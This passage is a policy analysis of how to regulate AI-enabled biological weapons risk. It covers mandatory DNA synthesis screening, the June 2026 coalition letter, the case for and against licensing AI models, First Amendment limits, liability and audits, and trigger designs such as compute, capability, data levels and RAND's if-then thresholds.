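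The European Commission proposed its own law in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology act. It would require screening by all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA and RNA in the European Union, and national authorities would audit them. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. Britain has detailed guidance but no comparable penalties.

| | Who has to comply | Who checks the sellers | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
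|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Mostly the sellers themselves | Loss of funding | Replaced |
| US policy, 2026 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | NIST tests sellers and screeners | Up to five years without federal funding | Full effect in October 2027 |
| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | All sellers to US customers | Auditors, under Commerce Department rules | $750,000 for a company | Not passed |
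| European proposal | All sellers and makers in the EU | National authorities | 5% of yearly global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The two maximum penalties are equal for a company with $15 million in yearly revenue. For a company with $300 million, the European penalty could reach $15 million, 20 times the maximum for a single American penalty. A large seller might treat the American penalty as a cost of doing business, but it would also lose all its federally funded customers if it lost its approved status.

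The Cotton–Klobuchar bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day it was introduced. NTI lists a second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, in the House, and wants the sponsors to combine the two. Congress had passed neither by early December. Like the Risky Research Review Act, both will lapse in January unless they pass by then, and NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

Quartz reports that opponents argue that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that compliance could burden small companies. The objection about subjectivity also applies to voluntary screening, since a careful seller has to make the same judgement. The burden on small companies is a more serious objection. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large sellers could gain from rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Free software, public standards and the bill's exemptions would reduce that advantage.

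### The June 2026 letter and its two readings

On 3 June 2026 a broad coalition published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists who signed it. The signatories include the chief executives of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI division. The heads of the DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, as did a senior executive of ATUM, which proposed the cheaper standard in 2009 under its former name, DNA2.0.

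The signatories want sellers to screen sequences, verify customers and record what they make. Records would let investigators trace material that passed the first check, and might deter some people who know their orders can be traced. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill does not expressly require record-keeping, so Congress would have to add that requirement to meet all the signatories' requests.

On the favourable reading, the AI companies are backing the most effective control available. Screening stops a physical step that any attacker using synthetic DNA has to take, and it would protect against users of every AI model, including those whose developers have made no commitments. The idea of screening also long predates chatbots. The signatories include Esvelt, Endy and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who is known for scepticism about claims made for AI. They describe the evidence on AI's present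 danger as "genuinely mixed", which suggests that they did not intend the letter to exaggerate that danger.

A less flattering reading is that the AI companies are steering regulation away from their own models. The signatories ask nothing of AI developers, although they cite AI products as the reason for urgency. DNA sellers would bear the costs. One signatory, Monrad, also advises the OpenAI Foundation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published Monrad's guide, *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the day after the letter came out. The DNA companies have an interest too, because a law would make their competitors bear the same costs.

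The letter was probably kept narrow to win broad support. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an organiser, Josh Wentzel, who called the measure "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". A letter that also called for AI licences would have lost many of its signatories. People who have worked on screening for decades also had good reason to welcome powerful allies. The letter does not argue against rules for AI, and the evidence above does not show that it was meant as a distraction.

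The record of test orders supports requiring screening, whatever the companies' motives. Those motives matter more if someone cites the letter as a reason to leave AI models unregulated. The letter makes no argument for that, and if anything, its reasoning counts against self-regulation by AI companies. Large DNA sellers have followed a common standard since 2009, with written rules and expert review, yet the signatories still think the public needs a law because other sellers can opt out. Developers of capable AI models can opt out of their industry's commitments just as easily.

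### What screening cannot stop

Someone who already has a dangerous germ doesn't need to order its DNA. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters worked with anthrax, so screening DNA orders would not have affected him. Others could steal a germ or find one in nature. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. Screening also does little to prevent accidents, since a careless hobbyist may order only material that looks harmless.

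The new American policy leaves gaps even when someone does need synthetic DNA. It doesn't bind sellers that serve only foreign or privately funded customers, and older benchtop machines will remain in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back but doesn't require it. Esvelt also criticises the policy's vague wording and the minimum length below which it requires no check.

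Even if the campaign succeeded, some companies would not screen fully. The Institute for Progress's target for 2030 is for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers. If there were still about 700 companies, nearly 140 could be shipping without one or both checks. The plan therefore also calls for policies that keep attackers from learning which companies these are.

Technology may weaken screening further. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that has strongly promoted screening, Monrad and colleagues (2026) say that recent advances mean checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They add that AI agents may make many current procedures inadequate without fixes. They remain optimistic about fixing the procedures but would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough. Sentinel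 Bio has begun a programme on other physical points of control, including automated laboratories, contract research companies and suppliers of live germs.

Screening also has a scientific limit, because a list can identify only sequences that resemble something already known to be dangerous. In 2010 a National Academies study found that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. AI makes this limit more important because it can propose proteins unlike any on the list. Mehta and Hopkins hope that NIST's newer standards, which focus on what a sequence does, will work better. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whether or not it started with purchased DNA.

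## Deciding for or against a licence

The DNA companies that signed the June 2026 letter stood to gain from a law that would bind their less careful competitors. Supporters of an AI licence also want to stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. They add that people outside the companies would suffer most of the harm from a biological weapon, and that nobody could undo that harm.

### The case for a licence

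Most victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would have had nothing to do with the model or its developer. The developer earns the revenue from a release while the public bears nearly all the risk, so a company that considers only its own gains and losses will take more risk than the public would accept. This is a reason for some kind of rule, but the rule could be a tax on risky releases or a right for victims to sue instead of a licence.

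The case for requiring permission in advance is that little can be done after a mistake. A regulator who discovers a danger in an open-weight model a month after release can do nothing about the existing copies. Paying the victims would not undo an epidemic, and the developer would probably run out of money. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic started by a released virus is 2.5 million deaths, which at a hypothetical $1 million per death would mean $2.5 trillion in compensation. Since a company can't lose more than it owns, the prospect of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

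Competition makes this worse by putting a developer that waits at a disadvantage, and Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause. A licence imposes the same delay on every developer it covers.

These arguments are strongest for open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model can switch it off, so a regulator with the power to order a shutdown could get much of the benefit of a licence without approving each release. It would not get all of it, because someone might misuse the model or steal its weights before the order came.

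### From Altman's testimony to calls for mandatory vetting

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the idea famous in May 2023, when he asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and have the power to revoke those licences. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Microsoft's president soon said much the same, but argues that a licence would not be enough by itself, especially if it covered only the most powerful models.

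*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea further that July. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They called for safety standards, reports to a regulator and enforcement, possibly through fines or licensing. A licence to release a model would resemble drug approval, while a licence to develop one would resemble the American rules for select agents and would also cover models that a company uses internally or that might be stolen.

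Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests large-scale harm and other rules seem inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They proposed matching the restrictions on a model to the findings of a risk assessment, and illustrated each level with an example from biology.

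| Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers schoolchildren's biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person does | Limits on who gets the weights, and close monitoring for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but could also help make germs more dangerous | Checks on users, limits on retraining and well-tested safeguards |
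| Severe risks that safeguards can't control | An assistant that can design a pandemic germ and order its manufacture by itself | No release |

Today's leading models have clearly passed the first level, and their developers already apply many of the third level's safeguards because they can't rule out severe risks. The second level's monitoring period would be of little use for a model that anyone can download.

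In September 2023 two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a framework for a law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body as the first of the framework's five pillars. *Oversight of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the body could audit licence applicants and private citizens could sue AI companies for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, written with the youth organisation Encode Justice, supported a similar federal licence with several tiers. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) does not record that the framework became law.

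Altman had changed his emphasis by May 2025. In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, Goldman (2025) contrasts his earlier call for a licensing agency with his new request for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". This is a reason not to count on the industry's support for a licence, though it doesn't bear on whether a licence is a good idea.

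The idea returned in 2026 mainly because of concerns about hacking rather than biology. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that the company at first kept it from the public, and the White House considered reviewing new models before release. In August, Sexton (2026) called in *Check Before Launch* for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models, with any that fail barred from release. Sexton, who works for the think tank Third Way, argues that voluntary testing can't last because a company can withdraw at any time. The proposal would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first, and decisions to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible.

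### Whether the danger is proven

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are among the best-known opponents of licensing. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they describe three features that make a government measure extraordinary: restricting people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdening people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

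A biological licence for AI developers would have the first two features. It would have the third only if a president imposed it, so a law passed by Congress would be easier to justify than an executive order with the same content.

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons (2026) doubts that officials could certify a model as safe at all. Lyons points out that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, while a model can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests. A certificate might therefore give people false confidence. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell also think simple drug-style approval fits AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define.

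A regulator could limit itself to deciding whether the developer had tested properly for biological misuse and whether the safeguards had withstood expert attack, without certifying that the model is safe in every respect. The lack of proof that AI helps novices is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Active Site trial could easily have missed a doubling of their success, and no public laboratory trial has tested the models of 2026.

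Lyons also cites Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as evidence that companies police themselves when the stakes are high. But this was one company's decision about one model, and other developers publish no biological testing. The present evidence supports requiring developers to test their models and let outsiders check the results, but it gives much less support to a power to refuse any new model.

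### Whether a licence protects large companies

Lyons argues that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of compliance much more easily than a start-up can. If a review cost $2 million, for example, it would add only 0.2% to the spending of a company that spends $1 billion a year, but a university group with a $1 million grant could not afford to apply. Lyons adds that developers might standardise their products to satisfy the regulator, which would reduce competition further.

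Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar argument in 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They described the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. They also thought concentration would create new dangers, because if thousands of apps depend on one company's model, a single security flaw affects them all. They would rather have academics, companies and nonprofits build and examine advanced models.

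One reply is to exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as organisations instead of regulating particular models or their uses. This would answer most of the objection for general-purpose models. But universities build most biological AI tools, so a rule limited to large companies would miss nearly all of them. A biological licence would need to cover the few dangerous tools, whoever built them, and the government might have to pay for the reviews. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers.

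### Whether officials would use the power well

Officials who know less than the companies they regulate may rely on those companies' judgement. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using independent experts, rotating staff and imposing a waiting period before officials take industry jobs. These measures all require money. Sexton puts the budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, at $15 million. Even if it spent everything on trials, CAISI could fund fewer than eight as expensive as Active Site's. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year.

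Ho and co-authors (2024) assess disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warn against rushing into heavy regulation before checking that it is feasible and serves its purpose. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* adds that a single AI super-regulator could duplicate or contradict existing agencies. A biological licence would avoid some of these problems because it needs a narrower range of expertise and the government already has reviewers who judge dangerous research, although they would have to learn how to test models.

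A skilled regulator might also abuse its power. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026), of the James Madison Institute in Florida, takes China as a warning. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Officials then started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. Loesel fears that an American government could begin by asking for protection against weapons and later demand to know why a model disagrees with federal policy, and so prefers voluntary testing by CAISI.

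Sexton replies that the government already has a veto, because it forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June 2026 without a licensing law. Dean Ball (of Ball and Ramakrishnan), a former White House adviser, takes a similar view in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He calls the administration's voluntary testing programme a licence in practice, and says that nobody knows what a company must do to get one. Ball's move to OpenAI, discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, gives him an interest in the question.

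A law with published standards and a right of appeal would probably restrain officials more than the present improvised arrangements do. But it would also make their power permanent, so every later government would have it. Limiting the licence to biological capabilities would reduce the danger of abuse, because officials would have less excuse to examine the political content of a model's output.

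### Developers outside the law's reach

Someone planning an attack would not apply for a licence. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan argued that governments could find unlicensed developers only by watching data centres, and that this surveillance would have to become harsher as training got cheaper. Training an image-recognition model to a given standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 processors for about two months.

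Some critics of a licence thought it would delay wider access to a dangerous capability by a few years at most. By 2026 they estimated that the best models were a few months ahead of those available to everyone. They argue that a government would have to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps even paid access to hosted ones, to hold back a capability for longer. They challenge supporters of a licence to say how far the restrictions should go, and whether they should also cover the movement of researchers between countries.

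The claim that a licence can't be enforced is in some tension with the claim that it would crush competition. Both could be true, however, if small law-abiding developers complied or gave up while foreign developers and criminals carried on.

Supporters can reply that even a short delay has value. In Righetti's AI scenario, expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year. If a licence kept the AI ability that causes this rise out of reach for three months, it would prevent about 3,000 expected deaths, assuming the added risk is spread evenly over the year. If the real effect of AI is near the bottom of Righetti's range, the same delay would prevent almost none. A delay is more useful if governments use it to strengthen their defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

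A licence could also cover foreign companies that sell access to hosted models in the country. It would do little about model weights that a foreign developer publishes online, so its value falls sharply once a model released this way has the same abilities as the licensed ones.

### The cost to research and medicine

A model that helps with weapons usually helps with vaccines too, so delaying it postpones benefits as well as risks. Delay also costs the developer money. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's argument that AI companies have only a few months to earn good returns on a new model before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that time.

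Earlier controls on biology show that these burdens can be large. The select agent rules probably made research on anthrax and Ebola more expensive, and the 2025 suspension halted tuberculosis projects. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, acknowledges that new models appear every few months while an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to act.

A firm deadline would limit the harm from delay. If a model leads the market for four months, a 30-day review that starts when the model is finished takes up a quarter of that period. The review would do less harm if officials worked alongside the company's own testers, or if approved scientists could use the model in the meantime. But nobody has measured how much medicine gains from having a model a month earlier, so neither side can show whether a delay does more good than harm.

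### Whether an American licence would be constitutional

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how a licence might survive a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher work for organisations concerned with the dangers of AI and think that restricting dangerous models is in the public interest.

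Mark and Scher begin with Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as an academic project and challenged a rule that required a licence to share it. A federal court agreed in 1996 that his software was a form of speech. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI models, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine and mean almost nothing to a human reader. The Supreme Court has not settled either question.

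Forbidding scientists to publish AI research would be a classic prior restraint and very hard to defend. Under the test that Mark and Scher take from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a court did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published related material, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. Such an order also quickly becomes pointless once the information gets out, as it did in that case.

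A licence to release a model would be an administrative prior restraint, which courts sometimes allow. Mark and Scher list four safeguards it would need:

1. The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. A company can challenge the decision in court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

Courts are stricter about rules that depend on what someone is saying. A test of whether a model gives out weapons information depends on that, so a court might require the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this standard for biological weapons. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did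 not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States.

The comparison is imperfect because the charity wanted to help named terrorist groups, while an AI developer releases a model to the public and usually has no contact with the people who might misuse it. A court could accept that preventing biological terrorism is a compelling reason and still decide that a licence restricts too many innocent users.

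Kapoor and Narayanan cite the history of encryption as a warning. The US government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, but court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. A licence for releasing model weights therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving in court, while a ban on publishing research probably does not. Mark and Scher add that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could run such a licensing system.

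### Disclosure, liability and outside audits

A duty to disclose is the mildest alternative to a licence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to start with transparency laws, which would produce the evidence for stronger rules later. He worries that detailed rules written too early could become "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that he also expects powerful AI within a year or two, which would leave governments little time to pass the stronger rules.

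Stanford HAI recommends that companies report harmful incidents and that outside auditors work under government oversight. The government could then learn about risks and check companies' claims without hiring a large staff. Incident reports are most useful for frequent, minor harms, such as the side effects of medicines, but there may be no minor versions of a biological catastrophe to learn from. For biology, the reports would therefore have to include near misses, such as a newly discovered jailbreak or a user the company referred to the police.

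Liability works through the fear of paying damages. Lyons favours it because each lawsuit shows which design choices caused harm, and industry standards can develop from the results. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* adds that insurers can encourage safer practices through their prices and conditions. People have begun to sue AI developers over other kinds of harm. One lawsuit, which blamed a chatbot in part for the death of a teenager, led Character.AI and Google to agree to a settlement in January 2026.

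Suing over an epidemic would be much harder. NTI points out that the AI developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project and the laboratory controls the experiment, but none of them sees everything. The victims might live in several countries, and establishing the cause might take years. If the attacker used an open-weight model on a private computer, there might be no record that AI was involved. Compulsory insurance would guarantee some compensation, but an insurer would cap its payments far below the cost of a pandemic. Liability is therefore better suited to laboratory accidents than to terrorism.

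When a harm would be irreversible, an outside audit is more useful than a lawsuit because it can find the danger before release, but only if the company has to act on the auditor's findings. Sexton warns that auditors paid by AI companies could end up giving approval without real scrutiny.

### Preparing society for misuse

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They object that limits on who may have AI models depend on a single chokepoint and fail if training suddenly gets cheaper. An attacker has to get past several other obstacles, such as buying materials and finding equipment. They therefore want better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who look for gaps in these controls. The same approach includes vaccines, protective equipment, and disease surveillance,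 which monitors hospitals and sewage for early signs of an outbreak.

These defences work whichever AI model an attacker used, and many of them also help against natural epidemics. Someone who prefers them can still support some mandates. Kapoor, for example, signed the letter that asked Congress to make DNA screening compulsory.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When the internet made new kinds of attack possible, companies improved their software and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. They acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a time. Such a period would be more dangerous in biology, because a company can send a software fix to millions of computers within days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and people may die in the meantime.

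Governments have also neglected this work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan think one reason is that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Jackson (2026), writing for RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

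| Measure | Can it prevent harm? | Does it work against foreign and open-weight models? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Only if someone acts on the report | Only if the developer is within the law's reach | An alarming report stops nothing by itself |
| Liability and insurance | Through fear of the cost | Poorly, because misuse is hard to trace | No developer could pay for a pandemic |
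| Outside audit | Yes, if the company heeds the auditor | Only if the developer is within the law's reach | The auditor may depend on the company |
| Screening, surveillance and vaccines | Screening can; the others limit the damage | Yes | Governments have to keep paying for them |
| Licence | Yes, if the regulator recognises the danger | Only if the developer needs permission before release | It can slow research and invite abuse |

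A government could combine any of these measures with a licence, but they compete for money and political attention. A government that had licensed AI developers might also wrongly consider the problem solved.

### Which findings would favour which rule

The choice depends on evidence about how much current models help people develop biological weapons, whether developers keep their voluntary commitments, and whether a binding rule would cover the developers that matter. On the first question, the important result is how large an effect the trials can rule out.

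Mandatory review suits a danger that is plausible but uncertain, because experts can judge each model on its own evidence. A licence is worth its greater burden when the danger is better established and an authority needs to inspect developers continuously or withdraw permission. Open-weight releases deserve stricter treatment than hosted models, because nobody can recall published weights if releasing them proves to be a mistake. The same evidence might therefore justify only a review for a hosted model but a licence for publishing its weights.

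| Evidence on uplift | Voluntary compliance | Coverage of a binding rule | What this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of current models, with novices and experts, rule out a large effect | Developers test their models and publish the results | Makes little difference | Voluntary rules, with a duty to disclose |
| Trials can't rule out a large effect | All the important developers keep their commitments, and outsiders can confirm it | Makes little difference | Voluntary rules, with outside audits |
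| Trials can't rule out a large effect | Some important developers don't test, or weaken their promises when these become expensive | The law reaches most of those developers | Mandatory expert review |
| Good evidence shows that a model greatly helps people towards a mass-casualty weapon | Developers release such models without adequate safeguards, or outsiders can't tell whether they do | The law reaches nearly all developers with the ability, or delays its spread long enough for governments to prepare | A licence |
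| Good evidence shows that a model greatly helps people towards a mass-casualty weapon | Makes little difference | Anyone can already download an equally capable model | Stronger defences first, and a licence only for abilities that open models still lack |

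## Designing the licence or review

A government that requires a review or licence must also settle which models need one, who examines them, what the developer submits and what the authority can decide. The criteria for which models are covered matter most, because a model that doesn't meet them gets no review.

| Trigger | When it applies | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | The largest general-purpose models | Small biological AI tools, and capable models that were cheap to train |
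| Measured capability | After training | Any model that does well on a test of a dangerous ability | Abilities that nobody tests for |
| Type of training data | Before training | Biological AI tools of any size that learn from sensitive data | Chatbots that learn from scientific papers, and data already in public |
| Release of weights | Just before release | Models that nobody could recall | Hosted models and stolen weights |

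### Training compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Developers can estimate it before they start, which makes it the easiest trigger to apply. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A US executive order from 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶.

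*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for such a threshold to work. Advanced models must need large computer clusters that officials can monitor, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Better ways of spreading training over many small clusters would undermine the first condition. The second weakens whenever developers get the same ability from less compute.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that covers only the largest model today would in three years cover every model trained with at least 1/64 of the leader's compute. Regulators also rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

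For biology, the bigger problem is that compute may be a poor measure of danger. Compute predicts a chatbot's abilities fairly well, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats as an open question whether it also predicts those of biological AI tools. A tool trained only on virus data might use a thousandth of a chatbot's compute and still be better than any chatbot at the one task that worries officials.

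The 2023 order tried to allow for this by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* notes that it was 10²³ calculations, three orders of magnitude below the general one. The lower threshold covers more small tools, but it doesn't distinguish a model of plant genes from an equally large model of human viruses. *Beyond Training* concludes that compute is a useful pre-screen for models that may be highly capable, but that it can't govern what happens after training. That seems right for general-purpose models, but compute isn't a good pre-screen for biological tools.

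### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do comes closer to the real concern, and companies' safety frameworks already work this way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three define the lower level in roughly the same way, as substantial help to people with modest training or resources. They differ on the higher level, which concerns experts and new kinds of weapon, and Google DeepMind publishes no threshold for it.

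The lower threshold can be hard to apply, even where the wording is similar. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that "it is hard to be confident" about whether a model passes the company's own lower threshold.

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the wording into a number that an auditor could check by estimating the expected harm from misuse with and without AI. This gave a rough but usable estimate for hacking. For biology, they concluded that no defensible number exists yet, because too few sophisticated attacks have occurred to check any estimate against. They also found no biological test that is hard enough to separate the newest models, accepted across companies, and broad enough to cover every stage from planning to attack.

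A numerical trigger could treat two models differently even when a trial can't tell them apart. In its trials of protocol writing, Anthropic treated a doubling of people's scores as a warning signal. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, while graders judged the next model slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that these differences may be noise. A law with a trigger of 2 would still have let through a model at 1.97 and caught one at 2.03.

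One proposal is a more cautious trigger for later use. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a computer would simulate many combinations of those estimates. The trigger would fire if AI raised the chance of success by more than a preset factor, such as 2, in at least a tenth of the simulations. The gain would have to come at the stages that depend on materials and hands-on skill, since models already do very well at the informational ones. Nobody has yet collected the estimates this would need.

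SecureBio likewise expects dangerous biological ability to emerge along a spectrum, with no single clear line. Chan and colleagues question whether anyone can reliably verify a model's capabilities, because software is much harder to account for than nuclear material. These doubts are a reason to use test scores to decide which models experts review, and to have the experts judge each of those models on all the evidence.

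### Type of training data

A trigger based on data can apply before a dangerous model exists, and it doesn't depend on the model's size. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), which grade data by what an AI model could learn from it. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed control |
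|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with activity logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, persist or escape detection | Accredited users, who also need a physical security key |
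| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe illness or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing facility |
| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Pre-screening, and the closest monitoring inside the facility |

The secure facility is called a trusted research environment. Scientists run their programs on the data there instead of downloading it, and staff or software check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. If a scientist trains a model on highly hazardous data inside the facility, Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the model's weights there too.

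The levels would cover only new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. They would change nothing for most biologists, and Bloomfield and colleagues also want officials to lift the controls on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

The scheme's higher levels mostly cover laboratory measurements of what a virus does, on the assumption that a model can't learn this from genetic sequences alone. That assumption still needs testing, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If larger models get good at this, the levels will need redrawing.

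The levels proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues are a good outline for a law, but they are too vague to enforce until someone defines them objectively. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing dual-use rules for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated", since people answer that differently, but they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They want an official board to replace it with definitions that name the virus families, the kinds of measurement and the quantities of data.

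### Release of weights

Publishing a model's weights is easy to define and hard to hide, and it is the last point at which refusing permission can have much effect. It also changes how much harm the same ability can do. Anterola and colleagues express this as a multiplier, which is 1 for a model available to the public through a company's service. The multiplier falls below 1 if the company restricts access and can rise above 1 for open weights.

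Nobody has measured these multipliers for biology. But if, for example, the multiplier were 0.2 for restricted access and 3 for open weights, two models with identical test scores would differ fifteenfold in the harm they add, depending only on how their developers released them. A trigger based on capability alone would treat them the same.

No single trigger is good enough, but the triggers work reasonably well together. Compute can determine which general-purpose models developers must report to the authority, and data levels can do the same for biological tools. Capability tests can then determine how strict the review should be. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the strictest standard should apply, regardless of which trigger led to the review.

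### RAND's if-then thresholds

An if-then rule pairs a specific, observable event with a response that everyone has agreed in advance. Officials who instead wait until a model looks dangerous to discuss what to do will lose time when they have the least to spare.

A good trigger prevents false alarms as well as missed emergencies. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) gives an example from 2023. Bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. There was no sign of this in the data, so Panjabi advised waiting.

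Lee and five co-authors (2026) apply the idea to biological AI tools in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report published on 8 December. Their framework lists hazardous capabilities that such tools might gain, with a risk threshold and a policy response for each. It also includes steps that officials can take before a tool reaches the threshold. They argue that nothing today ties guardrails to specific advances in these tools, and that existing rules don't allow a response to a new hazard in anything like real time.

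The approach had support well before the report. About 25 experts from government, industry and research met in Paris in 2025, and RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* records strong support for "modular" if-then frameworks. These let officials revise one threshold without reopening the rest. There may still be time to agree on the thresholds calmly. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes another RAND report's lead author, who said in August 2026 that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

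Choosing good pairs is harder than it sounds. Panjabi suggests three:

- If someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement, independent evaluators should test models before release.
- If someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory, developers of biological design tools should have to build in watermarks and tracing.
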